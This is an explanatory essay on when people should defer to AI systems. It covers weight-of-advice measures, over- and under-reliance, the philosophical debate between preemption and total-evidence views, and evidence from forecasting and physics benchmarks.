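# When to Defer to AI: Trust, Personal Experience and Expert Evidence

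## What it means to defer to an AI, and how deference is measured

Deference is believing something because a source says so, without judging it on one's own evidence. People defer to doctors, encyclopedias and friends who know about cars. They now also defer to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Suppose a woman is estimating how many hours it will take to repaint a house. She guesses 40, but a chatbot, given the number of rooms and the state of the walls, estimates 60. She has to choose one figure for her schedule. She can keep her own, adopt the chatbot's or choose something in between, but she won't know which was closest until the work is done.

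Consultations like hers are now common. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (the wording of the question changed in between), and 24% said they use them daily. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. A larger share, 60%, read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. These figures don't measure how many people believe the answers they get. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes user attitudes ranging from instrumental reliance, or using the AI as a means to get a task done, to near-total deference.

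### Deference and its neighbours

The woman could use the chatbot without deferring to it. She might treat it as a tool, for example to turn her notes into a shopping list, and check for herself that the list is complete. She could also check the 60-hour figure by painting one room, timing it and multiplying, and base her belief on the result. Or the chatbot's answer might persuade her by pointing out that she allowed for one coat of paint where the walls need two. She looks at the walls, agrees, and raises her estimate. A rough test for telling persuasion from deference is whether her belief would survive if she learned that the chatbot is bad at such questions. It would if it rests on the forgotten coat, but not if it rests on the chatbot's word.

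In practice, people often follow an AI's reasoning and defer to it at the same time, because most arguments contain premises that the listener cannot check. Suppose the answer adds that each coat needs a day to dry. She may follow the reasoning and still take the drying time on trust. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, a philosophical article about human experts, makes a similar distinction when it argues that laypeople can rely on experts without believing them on their authority.

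People who can check an AI's answer may not do so. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reported an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which 477 people asked a question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, and others had a button for verifying the answer. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button, but some of them had chosen to click and may have been more doubtful to begin with.

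People also defer on different kinds of claims. The figure of 60 hours is a claim about the world. If the chatbot's answer includes a statement that the figure is very reliable, that statement is a claim about the chatbot itself. Much of what the woman believes about AI also comes from other people, perhaps a colleague who strongly recommends it or a company announcing a new model. A capability assessment is any claim about what an AI system can do, whoever or whatever makes it.

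These objects of deference depend on one another. To know whether to accept the 60 hours, she would need to know how often the chatbot is right about such jobs. She has not counted, so she takes somebody's word for that as well. Asking the chatbot does not help, since its report on its own accuracy is one more answer of unknown accuracy. Published test scores help less than one might hope, because she can learn very little from them about the chatbot's accuracy on jobs like repainting a house. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, means to an everyday user.

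### Epistemic authority

If deferring ever makes sense, it is when the source is better placed than the person deferring. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines an authority relative to a particular person, domain, time, and goal, such as knowledge or understanding. The source must be substantially better placed than the person to reach that goal, and able and prepared to help. The person must also correctly believe that the source meets these conditions.

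The word "substantially" matters because, as Jäger observes, we would not normally call one party an authority for another if the first is right 80% of the time and the second 78%. How wide the gap must be depends on the circumstances, including what is at stake.

Whether a chatbot is an authority also depends on the person, the subject, the time and the person's goal. It may be an authority on income tax for a house painter but not for a tax lawyer, who would still do well to defer to it on Portuguese grammar. Authority can also lapse. Jäger discusses the example of a previously reliable doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day; the patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Companies replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, so a judgment about last year's model may not hold for this year's. A system that gives correct answers without intelligible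 reasons may serve someone who only wants the truth, but not someone who wants to understand it.

Expertise differs from authority. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, which Jäger discusses, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe is an authority for the child without being an expert on fish. Conversely, an expert who cannot or will not help a layperson is not an authority for that layperson in Jäger's sense. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. A reader therefore cannot decide whether to defer to a model just from the familiar claim that it "performs at expert level", because a reader who is equally good has little to gain.

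Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority for a person at all. They also disagree about how to treat an authority's answer. Some think it should replace one's own reasons, a view called preemption, while others think it should be added to them.

### Weight of advice

How far people do defer is a question for experiment, and psychologists have a standard way of putting it. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the distance moved as a fraction of the distance available:

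weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the woman starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and writes 55 in her diary, she has moved (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75 of the way to the advice. A score of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully.

The measure is useful because it takes account of a person's first estimate. A final answer close to the machine's doesn't necessarily show deference. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that some people move a long way towards the machine's answer, while others start near it.

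*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues take 50% as the rational benchmark for honest, independent advice, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one.

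That benchmark suits equals. A model in Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, shows what happens otherwise. Let *r* be the precision of the advice relative to one's own estimate, as one perceives it (precision here is the inverse of the variance of the errors). An ideal reasoner with those beliefs then settles on

final estimate = (first estimate + *r* × advice) / (1 + *r*)

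which makes the weight of advice *r* / (1 + *r*). Equal precision gives one half. The woman's 0.75 corresponds to *r* = 3: she is acting as if the chatbot's estimate were three times as precise as her own. Read this way, Bailey and colleagues' numbers are striking. A weight of 48% means that people treat even a highly recommended adviser as slightly *less* precise than themselves.

People can give advice from machines more weight than that. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a mean weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who received AI assessments of cancer risk. In a forecasting game that Liu and Sinchaisri ran with 69 people, those who saw recommendations from two AI sources at once gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight.

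The main limitation of weight of advice is that it does not measure whether the advice was right. If the painting takes 62 hours, the woman's move from 40 to 55 cut her error from 22 hours to 7. If it takes 41, the same move raised her error from one hour to 14. Her weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. The measure also does not show why she moved. She could reach 0.75 because she was reminded of a coat of paint she had forgotten, or because she took the chatbot's word. The measure therefore captures influence, and deference is only one source of influence. Experiments that show participants a figure without reasons come closest to isolating deference.

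Averages can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) note that a mean of 0.3 might come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Among their 89 participants, who judged the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, steady averaging was the most common pattern.

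The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 62 give a weight of 3. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strongly the advice influenced the answer.

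### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers sort cases by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. Over-reliance is following an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows the AI** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Person does not follow the AI** | Under-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

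Reliance in this sense is a behavior, and Ibrahim and colleagues insist on distinguishing it from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk, for example, may follow software he distrusts because his office requires it. The table therefore records what people did, and we can only infer what they believed.

Rosbach and colleagues give an example of over-reliance on AI. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates shown. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but they abandoned initially correct judgments for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%.

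The simple table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and laid out all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. Ten of the studies use a definition that counts it as over-reliance when a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, although the advice may have changed nothing. Another ten follow a stricter scheme by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which considers only the questions on which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes over-reliance under this scheme as giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. The stricter scheme better shows how the AI affected people's judgment, but it requires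 a first answer, which people outside laboratories often never form.

Rates of agreement or switching cannot replace either definition. If an AI is right on 90 questions out of 100, someone who always follows it scores 90, never under-relies, and over-relies on all ten errors. Avoiding both faults takes discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones case by case.

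How often people rely on AI too little or too much depends heavily on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI systems available, found under-reliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and over-reliance in 1.7% of the questions the teams had first answered correctly. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, so the patient gets the usual standard of care, but if she accepts a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. Under-reliance does more harm where the usual standard is poor or there is nobody to fall back on, and it could then be the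 worse fault.

All these measures are designed for one question with one piece of advice and one correct answer. Long conversations with a chatbot rarely fit this format. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one sentence of a reply and doubt the next, that influence builds up over many turns, and that questions about a career or a marriage have no correct answer to score against. They propose measuring outcomes, such as whether the user achieved their goal, weeks later if necessary. This approach is sensible but slow and expensive, and most of the available figures still come from simpler experiments.

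### First-hand experience and systematic evidence

People also judge AI by first-hand experience, which is what they observe when they use a tool themselves, without a comparison group. If the woman plans a dozen jobs with the chatbot and they go well, she has learned something, but she has not seen how the same jobs would have gone without it. Systematic evidence comes from a set method: a survey such as Pew's, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks scored in a fixed way), or a randomized trial.

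In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, such as one group that works with an AI and one that works without it. Because enthusiasm and skill don't determine who uses the AI, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran randomized experiments on how experience with an AI adviser affects people's reliance on it. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser randomly assigned to be always right or always wrong (some experiments added one that was right half the time). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate adviser 67% of the time and on the inaccurate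 one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right, and Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive. First-hand experience without feedback therefore did not make participants wary of an adviser that was never right, though they had only five conversations with it, and the researchers had picked questions that people find hard, which made errors difficult to spot.

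The woman with the house will get feedback once the last wall is dry, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to worry about a headache that then goes away may never get any. Trials are also limited, because they cover only the people, tasks and model that the researchers tested. By the time the results appear, users may have spent months with a newer model that has not been in any trial.

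## The case for letting a more reliable system's answer replace one's own

Suppose the woman with the house does get feedback, and over thirty jobs the chatbot's estimates were far closer to the actual times than hers. On the next job she again guesses 40 hours and the chatbot gives 60. According to preemption, the view that an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons, she should write down 60 and stop using her reasons for 40 to decide how long the job will take, even if they still seem good to her.

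### From commands to beliefs

The idea that another's judgment should replace one's own began with commands. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, discussed two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. If each then acts on their own view of who was right, they had no use for an arbitrator. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's claim that an authority's demand is a reason which "is not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but should replace some of them. It replaces the reasons that the authority had the job of weighing.

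In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz also proposed a test of authority called the normal justification thesis. Under this test, one person normally has authority over another if the second person will probably be better at doing what they already have reason to do by following the first person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applied both ideas to belief. Zagzebski (2014) restates them in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. When an authority believes something, she says, I have a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons. I am justified in treating the source this way if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what it believes than by working the matter out myself. Her larger aim was to reconcile authority, including that of the Catholic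 Church, with the modern value of autonomy. She argues that people who govern their own beliefs with care will notice that some others do it better.

Zagzebski allows that a GPS device can be authoritative, because authority depends on being better placed to get the answer right, and a source is in that position before it tells anyone anything. She adds that trust between people makes human authority stronger than a navigation system's. Whether an AI can be an authority in the full sense is a separate dispute.

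Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, supports preemption by pointing to how people criticize one another. If we tell a man he should take his doctor's word, we cannot also blame him for not weighing all the evidence himself. Similarly, parents who install cameras all over the house as a precaution do not trust the babysitter. This is a good argument about what deferring involves, but it does not show whether deferring is wise.

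### The track-record argument

The main argument that it is wise also comes from Raz, who imagined someone deciding whether to sell some shares. It runs as follows:

1. A financial expert makes the right choice more often than you do, and you know nothing else about her.
2. If you always follow her, you will be wrong exactly as often as she is.
3. If you weigh her judgment against your own, yours will sometimes win. (If it never does, the weighing makes no difference to what you do.)
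4. In the cases where yours wins, you swap a better judgment for a worse one.
5. So you will do worse than the expert overall, though perhaps better than you would alone. Only full replacement brings you up to her level.

Lange calls the corresponding position for machines "AI Preemptionism". On this view, when a user recognizes an AI system as an authority in a domain at a given time, the system's output should replace the user's independent reasons for or against the claim in question. Lange rejects the position, but he finds it especially appealing for AI because some systems in narrow domains are very accurate and don't get tired.

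Suppose an AI and a user each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong.

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The user and the AI disagree on 34 questions, of which the AI gets 27 right and the user gets 7. If the user always goes with the AI, they score 90. If they keep their own answer on a random fifth of the disagreements, they lose a fifth of the 27 and gain a fifth of the 7, which lowers their score by four to 86. If they keep it on a random half, they score 80.

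The word "random" matters because the argument assumes that the user cannot tell the 7 cases from the 27. A user who could would score 97. Raz makes this assumption in the first step by stipulating that you know nothing about the expert except that she is right more often.

Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it fails when the question is what to believe. An investor either sells or doesn't, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. The expert is also wrong more often when she and the layperson disagree. In the table, the AI is wrong on 3 of the 66 questions where the two agree (about 5%) and on 7 of the 34 where they differ (about 21%). A user who suspends judgment on all 34 would hold three false beliefs, while one who always follows the AI would hold ten.

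Zagzebski replies that the expert can also suspend judgment, and can advise the layperson to do so when the evidence is inconclusive. She concedes, though, that the answer depends on how much a person hates falsehood compared with how much they love truth. In the example, suspending judgment gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, so it is better only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good (27/7 ≈ 3.9). That could be true of a cancer diagnosis but is unlikely for a painting job, and the woman has to put some number in her schedule anyway.

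Keren also objects that a source can be more reliable than the user and still not reliable enough to believe. He imagines "ignorant Al", who is very likely to get a question wrong, and "sophomore Sue", who is slightly less likely to. Al would do better by copying Sue, but he would not be justified in believing what she says. Likewise, if an AI answers 40% of some set of hard questions correctly and the user answers 30%, a user who must bet has a reason to bet on the AI's answers but no reason to believe them.

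### Evidence the authority has already counted

The track-record argument is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal weight of advice, *r* / (1 + *r*), which never reaches 1. Even if the chatbot is three times as precise as the woman, she should move only to 55 under the formula, whereas under preemption she would move to 60. But the formula assumes that the two estimates have independent errors.

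Defenders of preemption can answer that her estimate is often not independent. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that an expert has typically considered everything the layperson knows about the subject, and has weighed it better. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she counts that evidence twice. Grundmann argues that her conclusion will then differ at least slightly from the expert's, and that a conclusion that differs for this reason is most likely irrational.

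Thomas Grundmann compares the layperson's reasons to the experience of a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but that is no longer evidence of their color, and looking again will not help. Philosophers call this kind of information an undercutting defeater. In a summary of their joint defense of preemption, Jan Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning what an authority believes has the same effect, because it gives the layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she can.

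This version of preemption is more modest than Zagzebski's. It holds only if the layperson has no reason to believe any of three things: that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The first condition needs particular attention with chatbots, because a chatbot has only what it absorbed in training, what it can look up and what the user types in. If the woman has a bad shoulder and paints slowly but hasn't told the chatbot, her reasons for a different figure still count. She can also mention it and ask again.

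Grundmann is stricter about answers that merely seem absurd. A rope 12 meters longer than the equator would stand about 1.9 meters above the ground all the way round (12 divided by 2π), though most people expect it to lie almost flat. An expert's answer can seem obviously false to a layperson because the layperson lacks training, so in Grundmann's view that impression alone is not a reason to reject the answer.

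### Formulas and clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from health and human behavior that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviewing the person, although such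 first-hand evidence might be expected to favor them.

In many of the studies the two methods performed about equally well, so the typical gap is smaller than the 20 points in the worked example. But a formula is inexpensive to use, so a small advantage is enough to justify using it.

Meehl allowed one kind of exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and it is right most weeks. If you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The broken leg is evidence that the formula leaves out, it is easy to verify, and its effect on the outcome is beyond doubt. Clinicians' reasons for departing from a formula are rarely as good. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions.

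### Forecasters and physicists

AI systems now have records of this kind on harder questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

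A tie gives professional forecasters no reason to replace their own judgment with the bots', since neither side is substantially better placed. But anyone who would do well to accept those ten professionals' forecasts now has about as much reason to accept those of the ten bots. The choice of bots matters, because a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, AI systems took the top two places in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

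The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a problem with that benchmark's prediction-market questions. Forecasters see the market's current price for each question, and 442 of them scored worse than that price. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none beat it. A user could therefore have done about as well by copying the price. Zagzebski's test compares a source only with oneself, so a source can pass even when a better one is easily available.

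AI's lead over human experts is clearer in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert from a neighboring specialty considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues judge that no single physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

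Astra's initial score was lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked their work, they found subtle errors, and after they corrected these, Astra's answers were right in every such case. A specialist who had trusted the original solution over Astra's would have rejected a correct answer for a wrong one, in their own field and on a problem they had set. These cases are few, but they are what we would expect if the track-record argument is right.

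### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can use an AI's answer without relying on its record. The AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the AI is right 90% of the time or 1%. People who accept the theorem are trusting the kernel, which is short enough for specialists to inspect.

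They also trust that the formal statement means what they think it means, which the kernel cannot check. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge gave a proof for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Someone who mistook the first theorem for the second would have been wrong even though the checker had worked perfectly.

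Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such checker, so a person who wants to defer on them has to rely on the system's track record.

### Which records carry over

An AI's track record supports deferring to it only on the kinds of questions the record covers. Suppose the AI's 90% is an average of 98% on 80 common questions and 58% on 20 unusual ones, while the user gets 70% of each kind right. The user should then follow the AI on the common questions and their own judgment on the unusual ones, but someone who knew only the average would defer to the AI on both. Chandra and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics. They found the best agents excellent at concrete calculations. But in their experience, which they acknowledge they cannot quantify, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard.

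The track record must also be for the specific system being used. On the same 50 problems, with the same access to the web, the five agents in *TheoPhysEval* scored between 42% and 98%, so "AI is better than physicists at this" is true of only some of them. Without web search, Astra fell to 92%. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, solved 26 problems without web search and 21 with it, largely because an early sign error in the run with web search spread through a set of linked problems. Each agent had only one run in each condition, so small differences mean little.

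Track records also go out of date, and an AI may now be better than its record suggests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, and he thinks his claim was probably true then but that AI forecasters are now close to top human performance. A reader who relied on his earlier judgment this summer would have rejected good forecasts. Formulas like those Meehl studied do not have this problem, because they stay the same until somebody changes them.

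A system's record may also have been measured incorrectly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which physicists re-examined model answers on standard physics benchmarks. They sorted the failures into mistakes by the model, mistakes in grading and faults in the benchmark, and found that the best models had come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks. Auditing failures can correct a score that is too low, but it misses questions on which the model and the answer key share a mistake, because those answers were marked correct. Shared mistakes are a real possibility in *TheoPhysEval*, where some of the specialists had used AI tools to help with their solutions.

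The track-record argument does not require the AI's errors to be independent of the user's. Suppose, in the worked example, that the user is also wrong on all ten questions the AI gets wrong. They then disagree on only 20 questions, and the AI is right on all of them. Keeping one's own answer in a random fifth of the disagreements still lowers the score by four points, because the AI still gets 20 more questions right than the user. Agreement becomes weaker evidence, however, since 10 of the 80 shared answers are now wrong, compared with 3 of 66 when errors are independent. Keren's strategy of suspending judgment on disagreements would no longer avoid any of the AI's errors. A user who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation would be most misled in this situation, and a second AI may not help if it was trained on much the same material and makes the same mistakes.

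## The case for counting the AI's answer as one reason among others

On the total evidence view, the woman with the house should treat the chatbot's answer of 60 hours as one more reason, perhaps a very strong one. She should weigh it together with her reasons for 40 hours and everything else she knows about the job.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Each side may call its own expert, and the jurors weigh what they hear against the rest of the evidence, without being told that an expert's testimony settles the matter. Lackey thinks we should always treat experts this way, as advisers, however good they are.

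An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who has not seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a brief word from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, and the oncologist may know that it is, but Lackey argues that she should not assert it as an expert because she could not respond if the patient challenged it.

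By that standard, a chatbot that explains its estimate is a better adviser than a program that returns only a number. But Lackey also suggests that when we can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, we can still tell which one explains more clearly or listens better. This is a risky way to judge chatbots, which are usually clear and patient whether or not they are right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, even the adviser that was always wrong often persuaded people who got no feedback.

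Lackey also criticizes the track-record argument. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that we should follow a recognized authority every time. Lackey replies that a person could match the rats without discarding any reasons, by giving the authority so much weight that it always won. A person who followed the authority except when they knew it was wrong would do better still. That is correct, but it only helps people who can tell when the authority is wrong.

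Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, argues that deference should come in degrees, as expertise does. Under preemption, your own reasons suddenly lose all their weight once a source is enough better than you to count as an authority. Dougherty proposes a weighted average instead. Suppose Maria, an expert, is 80% confident of some claim, and he would be 90% confident on the same evidence. If her opinion deserves twice the weight of his, he should settle on (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or about 83%. If it deserves only 10% more weight, he should settle on just under 85%.

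Dougherty thinks it makes sense to set one's own thinking aside in only two situations. The first, which he considers merely theoretical, is being certain that one has no idea what one is doing. The second is learning in advance that the source is so much better that working on the question would waste time. He regards this as a practical reason not to start, rather than a reason to ignore evidence one already has. This second situation probably covers much everyday chatbot use.

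Averaging suits this example because Maria and Dougherty are judging the same evidence. If they had instead reached 80% and 90% from separate evidence, on a claim that began at even odds, they should multiply their odds. Multiplying 4 to 1 by 9 to 1 gives 36 to 1, or about 97%, which is higher than either figure. The right way to weigh two opinions therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which someone consulting a chatbot rarely knows.

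Other defenders of the total evidence view are more moderate than Lackey. Jäger and the philosopher Katherine Dormandy accept that replacing one's own reasons can be appropriate, for example when a person is clueless about a question and knows the authority is highly reliable. But Jäger thinks getting the right answer is only part of what we want from authorities. Some, like Socrates in Plato's dialogues, help people see how their own reasons fit together, which they can't do if people have put those reasons aside.

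### Lange's three objections and the replies to them

Lange takes three objections that philosophers had already raised against preemption and argues that AI makes each of them more serious.

One objection is that preemption leads to uncritical deference, because even a good authority may not have considered everything that the person deferring to it knows. Jäger illustrates this with a story told by the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him, without explaining why, to take a different route at 5,500 feet. Bocheński eventually did as he was told, although his reasons for the original plan may have been good and the instructor may never have considered them. Lange expects the problem to be worse with AI, because a system's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has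 already taken their reasons into account.

Preemptionists reply that their view does not cover reasons the authority may have missed. Grundmann adds that it also does not apply where the layperson has the better method. If a doctor tells you from a brain scan that you are not in pain, you can reject the claim, because you feel the pain and the doctor has only the scan. This answers the objection well in theory, but Lange is worried about what users will assume. Telling users to count only the reasons an AI lacks does not help someone who thinks it has them all. Any rule with an exception for missing evidence, including Lange's own, has the same weakness.

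Preemption may also entrench the views of people who already trust a bad source. Lackey describes someone raised among white supremacists. She may sincerely think she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what her community believes, because she judges this using beliefs the community gave her. Preemption would then make it rational for her to accept the community's teachings and disregard evidence against them. Lange argues that AI can entrench people's views less visibly, by shaping what they read and see.

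Grundmann replies that people can use social evidence, his term for what they know about the opinions of others. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills can refuse, because he would have heard of such doses if doctors ever prescribed them. If the patient lives in a community with no access to other medical opinion, Grundmann accepts that it could be rational to believe the doctor, since rational beliefs are sometimes false. Jäger points out that the supremacists' leaders are not authorities if an authority must really be better placed to know. That protects the definition, but it does not help people who can't tell whether their leaders are better placed to know.

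Like preemption, the total evidence view does not help her much if all her evidence comes from the same community. Someone who gets the news from a chatbot and then asks the same chatbot whether the news is true is in much the same position under both views.

The remaining objection is that people who preempt lose their own grounds for what they believe. Suppose the woman has a good reason to think that the job will take more than 50 hours, and the chatbot agrees. Preemption tells her to base her belief on the chatbot's answer alone. Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, considers this a step backwards, because two reasons often support a belief better than one. If *a* is the fact that the authority believes a claim *p*, and *r* is one's own reason for it, then

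Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a* alone)

Lackey adds that someone who has ignored all other evidence may have no basis for deciding what to believe if she later stops trusting the authority. Lange thinks the loss of reasons is greatest with systems that give an answer without explaining it. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any medical grounds for it.

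Grundmann answers that even when a layperson and an expert agree, the layperson may have been right by luck, so it is safer to rely on the expert. He also thinks a layperson can defer and still learn. She can accept the answer first and then, as an exercise, try to reach it from her own reasons, much as students use an answer key. If she regularly arrives at what the expert said, she has become an expert herself and can rely on her own reasoning. This deals with most of the worry about lost grounds, but only for people who do the exercise. It does not refute Dormandy's inequality, which is hard to deny when *r* is something the authority never considered.

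### Whether AI shows signs of failure

The objections about entrenchment and lost grounds both rest partly on Lange's claim that AI systems "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". People notice when a human expert hesitates or contradicts herself, but Lange thinks AI users get no such warning.

Lange presented the paper at a conference in autumn 2024, and his main examples are systems for reading medical images and trading shares. The claim still fits many such programs, but it is no longer true of chatbots. Current models commonly write out intermediate steps, or a summary of them, before they answer. They often indicate uncertainty, and they give reasons when asked.

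A chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Its displayed reasoning can also help, provided the mistake appears in it and the reader can spot it. The woman would notice if the chatbot's explanation gave the house five bedrooms instead of four, but she might not notice a wrong drying time. Current chatbots do show signs of possible failure, but users don't know how far to trust those signs, so Lange's objection still has some force.

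### Lange's conditions, and whether they differ from preemption

Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view for AI. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable. (The chatbot has a good record on houses, but the job is a church.)
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors. (It always underestimates bathrooms.)
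3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. (The woman has not mentioned her bad shoulder.)

Otherwise, Lange says, the user defers.

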